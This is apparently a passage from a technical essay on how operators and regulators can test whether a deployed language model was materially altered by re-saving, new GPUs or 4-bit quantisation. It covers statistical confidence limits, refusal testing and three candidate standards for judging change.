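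These are good reasons for a regulator, but profiles leave out much of what an operator's customers would notice. In the CAPA example, if easy and hard questions are spread evenly, the two profiles are the same even though 60 answers switched between right and wrong. Profiles also leave out propensities, which are what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model could lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests without its profile changing. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a propensity profile in future work.

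The profile can also shift a lot when few answers change. This happens if a model keeps all its answers to easier questions but improves sharply at the next level of difficulty. An operator with the resources should therefore use both measures, and test refusals separately.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 independent prompts and finds no difference. If the true rate of differences is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be that high.

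| Prompts tested, no difference found | Highest rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Affected requests per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

These limits apply only to the population the prompts were drawn from. Testing a thousand general-knowledge questions puts no limit on changes in answers to requests for weapons advice. The prompts must also be independent. Twenty rewordings of each of 50 questions make 1,000 prompts but may provide little more information than the original 50.

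Kadadekar's corrected estimate is that batching changes safety behaviour in about one in 600 comparisons. At that rate, a 1,000-prompt test would find no changes, and so miss a real effect, 19% of the time.

Accuracy can be compared more precisely when both versions answer the same questions. If 5% of answers switch between right and wrong, with gains and losses equally likely, the difference in accuracy over n questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.05/n), or 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 questions. If the versions were tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions and each scored around 70%, the standard deviation would be about 2 points.

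Refusal tests need harmful requests, borderline ones and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The engineer should count refusals that became answers separately from answers that became refusals, because the two could cancel out in a net total. Someone also has to read the changed responses, since automatic scoring can wrongly count a reworded refusal as a change in behaviour, as it did in Kadadekar's first experiment.

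If the logits are available, an engineer can measure the probability of a rare response directly. Suppose the original model has a 0.1% chance of starting its response to a dangerous request with a particular phrase of agreement, and the changed version has a 0.5% chance. In 1,000 samples from each, the phrase would appear about once from the original and five times from the changed version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With teacher forcing, the engineer can feed the phrase to both versions and calculate its probability in each. This calculation covers only one phrase, so the test should include many possible openings, and sampling is still necessary to find harmful responses that nobody anticipated.

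### Choosing a standard

The JRC study's requirement of identical results is too strict for ordinary traffic, because an unmodified service can give different answers when sent the same prompt twice. Under that requirement, the difference would wrongly count as proof that the operator had altered the model.

A loose tolerance can miss important changes. If dangerous requests make up less than 1% of traffic, a model could stop refusing all of them and still pass a test that allows an average total variation of 0.01. The tolerance should therefore apply to each important category of prompt as well as to the average.

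There are three more workable standards. One is bit-identity under fixed conditions, where both deployments process the same tokens in the same batches. The result is a clear yes or no, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Passing is strong evidence that the computation is unchanged, but a failure gives almost no information about whether users will notice a difference. The test conditions also need to match the new service. If the operator runs larger batches on the changed deployment than before, users may get different outputs even though it passed the fixed-batch test.

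Another standard requires the difference to stay within baseline variation. Gao and colleagues took a similar approach in their audit, treating both full precision and FP16 as legitimate ways to run a Llama model and failing a service only if its responses differed significantly from both. This avoids blaming a provider for an ordinary choice of precision, but it makes the test less likely to detect a real alteration.

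This standard's main weakness is that it allows an unstable service to change more than a stable one. It would also allow gradual drift if an operator compared each version only with the one before. The operator should therefore keep the original deployment's results as a permanent reference and set an upper limit on the baseline. The baseline should be recorded while the service is known to be healthy, since one measured during the Claude faults of August 2025 would have included some of the bad answers as normal behaviour.

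The third standard is no material change in capability or risk. This is closest to what regulators and customers care about, and to the European Commission's test for a modified model. It is the most expensive standard to apply, and it can miss harm that nobody thought to test for. The operator should set the acceptable losses before seeing the results, for example at most one percentage point on each main task and no increase in harmful answers above a stated rate.

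It makes sense to apply the standards in that order, because bit-identity can end the investigation early and the baseline comparison shows how much further testing a change needs. But only a material change in capability or risk justifies saying that the operator altered the model in a way that matters.

### A re-saved file, a new GPU and a 4-bit release

| Change | Bit-identical under fixed conditions? | Within baseline variation? | No material change? |
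|---|---|---|---|
| Re-saved file | Yes, if every weight keeps its value and the engine does the same arithmetic | Yes, if bit-identical | Yes, if bit-identical |
| New GPU generation | Usually not | Often close, but needs measuring | Probably, but needs testing |
| 4-bit release | No | Usually not | Depends on the model and method |

If the weights and logits of the re-saved file match the original's, the model was not altered, and benchmark scores are unnecessary. If only the weights match, the engineer should check for a changed number format or kernel before considering the other standards.

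A move to a new GPU generation normally fails the bit-identity test. It may also fall outside the baseline, because Cankaya found that the GPU product usually affects the results more than the batch size does. The same move could pass at a company that already runs both kinds of GPU, because its baseline would include this difference, but fail at a company that has only the old kind.

This quirk of the standard does not indicate that the second company altered its model. When Yuan and colleagues sampled many answers, average scores barely changed between configurations, so rounding alone is unlikely to cause a material change. The operator should still test capabilities and refusals through the live service, because OpenAI found slightly worse performance on some of its older machines. If those tests show no material loss, it is reasonable to call the model unaltered.

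The 4-bit release has different weights from the original. By Felicio's figures, the typical divergence after plain rounding to 4 bits corresponds to changes in roughly 4% to 19% of next-token choices, depending on the model and text. Batching changed about 1% or less in most of the models Chu and colleagues tested. Better quantisation methods narrow this gap, but the 4-bit release will probably still fall outside the baseline.

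Whether the change is material depends on the model. Of the 4-bit versions described earlier, Llama-3.3-70B kept almost all of its average benchmark score, while the smallest Qwen3 model lost about a quarter of its accuracy. The small model fails the third standard. The large one has passed only the capability part, and its operator would still need to test refusals before claiming that nothing material had changed. Even if it passes, customers should know they are getting a 4-bit version, because many individual answers will differ.

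Pacchiardi and colleagues hope that regulators could eventually avoid testing every release. They propose quantising several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits by different methods and checking whether the bit width and method predict how the capability profile changes. Bit width alone is unlikely to predict this, because the 8-bit schemes differed widely in Dutta and colleagues' tests.
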